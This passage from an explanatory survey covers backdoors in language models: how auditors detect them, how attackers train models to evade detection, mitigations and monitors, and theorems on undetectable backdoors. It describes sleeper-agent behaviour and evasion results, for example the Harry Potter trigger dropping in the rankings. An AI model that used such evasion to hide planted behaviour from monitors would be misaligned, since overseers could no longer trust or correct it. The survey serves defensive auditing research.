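A high score marks an input that the suspect handles in a way the anchor never learned. Usefully, prompts near the trigger score highly too. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518, about six standard deviations above normal, although an ordinary mention of the books didn't activate the backdoor. A group expressing obsession with other fictional worlds also stood out. An auditor reading the top of the list would have had a good idea of what to try next.

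A real audit would be harder, because the researchers had specified a few of the 518 groups for being close to a trigger. All the suspthe models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. If a trigger is a random string, it has no neighbouring subjects, so the method can at best show which requests the backdoor affects. Some anchors shared only a model family with their suspect, which made it hard to separate tampering from ordinary differences in the two models' refusals.

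An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, using different prompts for the extra training. At the strongest setting, the telltale group fell to 16th place with one choice of prompts and 86th with another, but the backdoor then worked on only 35% and 13% of triggered inputs, respectively. They conclude that evading detection means sacrificing the backdoor. But at a milder setting, the group ranked 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker who needs only occasional success.

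### Searching from a feared behaviour

An auditor who is worried about a particular behaviour can search for its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's activations that would produce a known bad action, then tried to interpret those changes as a description of the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". The approach worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

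*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to output its own trigger, and reports precise answers. But the adapters described earlier recovered none of 100 trigger codes, so success may depend heavily on the type of trigger and on the training. The auditor also has to test any answer, since a clean model trained to output triggers could produce a false one.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques on a benchmark of poisoned models. Some could flag a model as poisoned, but none reliably found the backdoor. The searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Clean models have jailbreaks too, so a prompt that produces the feared behaviour isn't evidence that anyone planted a backdoor.

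Poisoning can leave side effects that are easier to see than the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that some backdoored models had unusual scores on truthfulness tests, and that models became easier to jailbreak in general. Without the original, though, an auditor can't easily tell a damaged model from one that was never very good.

### Acting while doubt remains

Someone who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor still has to decide what to do with it. They can replace it, train it further, merge it with another model or restrict its permissions without detecting anything. They can also monitor it, which requires detecting bad behaviour when it happens but not finding the backdoor beforehand.

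Replacing a suspect model is the most dependable choice when another model can do the job. Microsoft's scanner doesn't repair the models it flags, and AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* describes discarding them as the main recourse. Replacement also makes sense for a model that has passed only a weak test, if a well-documented alternative is available. Another model from the same maker doesn't solve the problem, because the doubt is about the maker.

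Further training is much less reliable. In Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent experiments, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Clean fine-tuning also did almost nothing to Khilar's backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to a more promising technique, targeted latent adversarial training. It searches for changes to a model's internal activations that bring out a specified bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. In the models tested, this improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, but the defender has to specify which behaviour to suppress.

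A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the training worked. Even a falling attack success rate can mislead. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) planted backdoors that make an agent first announce that it has recognised the trigger, then carry out the malicious task. This lets researchers measure recognition and action separately. The action can become rarer while the model still recognises the trigger, in which case part of the backdoor remains in the weights and later training might revive it.

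Merging dilutes an edit. If the suspect is the only backdoored model among *n* fine-tunes of the same base, averaging all their weights leaves the backdoor edit at 1/*n* of its strength. Because the network is not linear, the behaviour doesn't weaken in proportion, and the backdoor may disappear or keep working. Averaging also dilutes the features that made the suspect worth using. A backdoor that all the models share keeps its full strength, just as it survives the reconstruction of a base. Merging also requires another compatible model, which someone with only one published model may not have.

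Monitors can watch a model's outputs or its activations. *ConfGuard* (2025) relies on the observation that backdoored models write their planted text with abnormally high and steady confidence, whereas normal text has points where several words are plausible. The method suits long fixed replies, but it is unlikely to catch a one-character error in a software package's name, because the error is too short for a pattern to form.

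Evidence on activation monitors conflicts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple probes, built from pairs of general sentences unrelated to the trigger, that almost perfectly detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Zhong and Raghunathan built similar probes for one of their poisoned-feedback models, which separated harmful requests from harmless ones but couldn't cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. An operator can't assume that a probe that works on one backdoor will work on another.

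Restricting permissions limits the damage from any backdoor that acts through tools, even if no one finds it. The download in the Lazarus demonstration would have failed on a server that blocks connections to unapproved addresses, whatever the trigger was. An operator can also run a coding model in an isolated environment without passwords or customer data, and require a person to approve any command that deletes files or sends information out.

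Restricting a model's permissions does not stop a backdoor that does harm through the model's answers. When BadSeek marks a malicious email as safe, it uses only the permissions its job requires. An operator who keeps such a model needs an independent check on its answers, such as a second email filter from a different maker.

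## What no inspection of the weights can settle

Every method for examining a suspect model without its original misses some backdoors. Better methods might miss fewer, but cryptographers have proved that for certain kinds of model, no test of the finished weights can do much better than guessing. Most of these proofs concern a maker who trained the backdoored model from scratch, so there is no clean original to compare it with. None of them covers language models as developers release them today.

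### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines an undetectable backdoor by comparing two training procedures. The honest procedure uses random numbers, for instance as starting weights, so the same data can lead to many different models, some more probable than others. The malicious procedure returns a backdoored model and a secret key for using the backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if an auditor who is given one model can do almost no better than guess which procedure produced it.

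The strength of this guarantee depends on what the auditor can see and how long the auditor can compute:

- **Black-box undetectable:** the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs.
- **White-box undetectable:** the auditor also has every weight and, in the 2022 definition, the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that this guarantee is strictly stronger, because a white-box auditor can run every black-box test as well.
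- **Computationally undetectable:** no efficient test works, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Like most cryptography, this rests on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard.
- **Statistically undetectable:** no test works, however long it runs, because the two procedures produce almost the same models with almost the same probabilities.

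The key to one of these backdoors lets its holder turn any input into one that misleads the model, without a fixed trigger like "Quartz ledger:". Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. With the key, the firm could tell any applicant which small details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, to get the loan approved.

### Theorems about efficient tests

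The first theorem from 2022 shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, a maker can give any classifier a black-box undetectable backdoor. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree, so testing the classifier's behaviour cannot practically reveal the backdoor. Reading the weights can, because the logic that checks the signature is explicit in them and easy to find, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026).

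Goldwasser and colleagues also proved white-box undetectability, but only for networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random. Their proof for random Fourier features, which apply a wave-like function to random combinations of the inputs, assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Their proof for networks with ReLU, a common activation function, assumes that it is hard to detect a fully connected group hidden in a large random network of links. In both cases the maker uses the agreed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Publishing those numbers doesn't help the auditor, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly generated ones.

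This theorem shows that the backdoor is hidden, but not that the key gives an attacker much advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the random Fourier features version, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that mislead the model even more strongly. An honestly trained model would have had the same weakness.

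*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, provided the maker obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can make sense of its code. The theorem uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form that makes any two programs with the same behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently. It also assumes that honest makers obfuscate their models, since otherwise the obfuscation itself would be suspicious. The version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

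Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as far from practical. Developers of open-weight models don't use it, so a model obfuscated this way would stand out immediately.

### A theorem about all tests

The 2026 theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues doesn't depend on the auditor's computing power. It uses total variation distance, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. For two procedures that produce model *x* with probabilities P(x) and Q(x), it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

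d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose training can produce only three models.

| Model | Honest procedure | Backdoored procedure | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| C | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

The differences add up to 10 points, so the total variation distance is half that, or 5%. An auditor does best by flagging model C. This catches 25% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones. No test can make the gap between those two rates larger than the total variation distance. If 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, a flag raises the chance that a model is backdoored from 1% to about 1.25%.

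The limit applies to a single model. An auditor with hundreds of independently trained models from the same maker could count how often C appeared and distinguish a rate of 25% from one of 20%, but most makers publish far fewer models.

The theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer is a matrix of normally distributed random numbers that reduces the number of dimensions, and training never changes it.
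2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

If the first layer turns *n* inputs into *m* outputs, the distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and 100 outputs, √(m/n) is 1%. Bogdanov and colleagues show that this bound is nearly exact. Summing the squares of the first layer's entries is a quick test that distinguishes the two kinds of model with an advantage of this order, because the total tends to be slightly smaller in a backdoored model.

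The formula gives a much weaker guarantee for small networks. In the paper's demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer reduced 784 inputs to 256 outputs, which makes √(m/n) about 57%. The paper leaves the exact distance at practical sizes to future work.

Their backdoor also lets the key holder take any input and find a different one that produces almost the same output. A system that compares outputs to decide whether two pictures match could then accept a false match. Most research on adversarial inputs concerns the opposite case, in which small changes to an input greatly alter the output. Unlike the planted behaviours in language models, the key doesn't make the model carry out a hidden command.

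Without the key, no efficient method can find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. This part of the theorem again assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. In a test with a single layer of 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the key produced a pair whose outputs differed by 0.00000000016, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03. But the statistical guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss it, but they haven't proved that.

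### What the theorems mean for subtraction

An auditor with a trustworthy original can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and see every edit, even one that leaves the weights looking ordinary. None of these theorems rules this out, because none implies that a modified copy has the same weights as its original. For example, if someone changes the seventh digit in a list of 1,000 random digits from 3 to 8, the new list looks just as random as the old one. Nobody who sees only the new list can tell that it was edited, but anyone who has both lists can find the change at once.

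The white-box theorems from 2022 and the 2026 theorem about fixed random layers apply to an auditor who has only the backdoored weights, because the maker trained the model and published no others. The auditor couldn't produce a reference by retraining honestly on the same data, because a run with different random numbers ends with different weights.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) come closer to the case of a modified copy in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They proved, under a hardness assumption, that no efficient test can tell certain backdoored copies of existing image classifiers from copies with only harmless random noise added. Subtracting the original weights from those of such a copy would still disprove a claim that nobody had changed them, but the theorem concerns whether the change is a backdoor. The maker would also have to explain why anyone would add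 noise to a finished model.

### Evidence about the random numbers

In the theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues, the two training procedures differ only in how they generate the random numbers for the first layer. The training data and the rules for updating the weights are the same. Much of the evidence that would normally reassure an auditor therefore can't rule out a backdoor. A search of the data would find no trace of it, and rerunning the training from the maker's saved first layer would reproduce the suspect model, including its backdoor.

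The auditor needs evidence of where the numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to get it:

- The client supplies the random numbers.
- The maker proves that it generated them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together, which works as long as at least one of the servers is honest.

A recorded seed could also help. If the maker says the first layer came from a standard random-number generator, the auditor can run the generator with the same seed and compare the results. A matrix prepared to contain a strong backdoor would be very unlikely to match. Saving the seed takes almost no effort, but the maker has to do it when the layer is generated. A signed record of the training is useful for this check only if it covers that step.

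Proving that the firm carried out the whole training run honestly takes substantial resources, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn that it also requires a standard algorithm that the client can specify in advance. If the client is paying for the firm's expertise as well as its computers, the firm chooses the method, and those choices are much harder to check.

A user can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input before the model processes it, which can mask the small change that the key holder made. The user has to know roughly how large that change can be. A maker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it, possibly so well that the noise needed to stop it would ruin the model's normal answers. The signature-based backdoors survive further training, and whether the white-box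 ones can also survive it was an open question in 2022.

### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

These theorems let the maker choose random numbers or weights directly. Someone who can only put poisoned examples into the training data has less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such a person cannot install a trigger rule that is impossible to reconstruct. The argument has three steps:

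1. The attacker uses a secret rule to decide which training examples count as triggers, and trains the model on the labelled examples.
2. If the backdoor then works on new inputs, the training has learned the rule from those examples.
3. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well.

A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore too hard for the attacker to install. A secret key doesn't change this, because it can influence the model only through the labels.

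Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The attacker and the defender had the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers. The table gives the range of scores across the four models. Guessing would score 50%.

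| Secret rule | Attacker's model on its training examples | Attacker's model on new inputs | Defender's model on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret combination of all 16 numbers | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. The defender failed too, but there was no working backdoor to defend against.

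Kaneko also repeated three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choice. The attacker's models averaged 79% to 90% accuracy and the defender's 80% to 88%. Designing these attacks to evade particular detectors did not make their rules harder to learn.

The argument doesn't cover how an auditor would get labelled triggers. Kaneko says that reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists, and that having the weights doesn't by itself provide examples. The examples might come from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or from investigating an incident.

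In one experiment, the defender used an existing search method to find likely triggers in the backdoored model. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, the search worked as well as having true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. The search looked for inputs that made the planted reply more likely, so the defender had to know that reply, which most auditors don't.

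Khilar regards recovering trigger tokens from a weight difference as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim. Khilar also notes that an auditor can test a recovered trigger on the model, so recovering one amounts to detecting the backdoor. Where a theorem rules out detection, it therefore also rules out recovering a trigger.

### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who receives a model and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. This is easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor. They chose it because the 2022 theorems had shown that judging a model without any such input can be impossible.

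In their game, the attacker first chooses a clean function. The trigger is then chosen at random, and the attacker must change the function's answer on that trigger while changing at most a fraction ε of all its answers. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the clean and backdoored functions impossible to tell apart, and no defence would work.

One defence is to relearn the model's function many times, each time from a small random sample of the model's answers, and find the majority answer of the relearned versions on the suspicious input. Suppose the backdoor alters one answer in a million and each sample contains 1,000 answers. About 99.9% of the samples will contain no altered answer, so the relearned versions will usually give the clean answer. If the model's answer differs from the majority answer, the defender rejects the input.

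This works only if a small sample is enough to learn the function. The relevant measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which a class of functions can produce every combination of yes-or-no outputs. Functions that return yes for numbers at or above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because any of them that returns yes for 3 must also return yes for 5. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can succeed reliably if, and only if, ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

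With limited computing time, a program can efficiently defend any class that it can efficiently learn. Some classes, such as decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to an input and gives its answer at the end of a branch, called a leaf. Changing the answer for only a tiny share of inputs requires an unusually long branch, so the defender can check how many questions the suspicious input went through. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep.

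The other extreme is the class of circuits of any reasonable size, which includes obfuscated programs. If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for the whole class, even when the defender has the trigger.

### Whether current language models meet the conditions

The white-box theorems don't cover ordinary language models, because developers train the first layer instead of leaving it random, and they don't obfuscate the finished model. Language models also use attention, which the networks covered by the 2026 theorem don't have. Even an ordinary image classifier with ten possible answers would probably fall outside that theorem, because its later layers have to reduce many dimensions to ten.

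Auditors may be unable to detect some backdoors in language models, even though no theorem proves this. Attackers can already evade particular detectors without a proof, and the proofs have expanded from networks with one hidden layer in 2022 to deep networks and existing image classifiers in 2026. Eggen and colleagues also describe an earlier method for language models that makes the trigger impossible to find efficiently, even with the weights, but doesn't make the model look honestly trained. An auditor might therefore notice something strange in the weights and never learn what it does.

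Kaneko's conditions are closer to practice, since most of the language-model backdoors that researchers study come from poisoned training examples. By Kaneko's argument, a defender with as many labelled examples as were used to plant BadSeek's backdoor could learn when BadSeek misbehaves. But an auditor who receives a suspect model before anyone has seen it misbehave normally has no such examples. The argument doesn't cover Lazarus, which changes neurons directly instead of teaching the model with labels.

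Christiano and colleagues' guarantees don't apply directly to real attacks on language models either, because real attackers choose their own triggers. Language models are also so large that limits based on the VC dimension are loose, as Kaneko notes of a similar bound.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in the looser sense of being very hard to understand. They suggest that in that case, access to the whole training process, including the data, might be enough to find the trigger.
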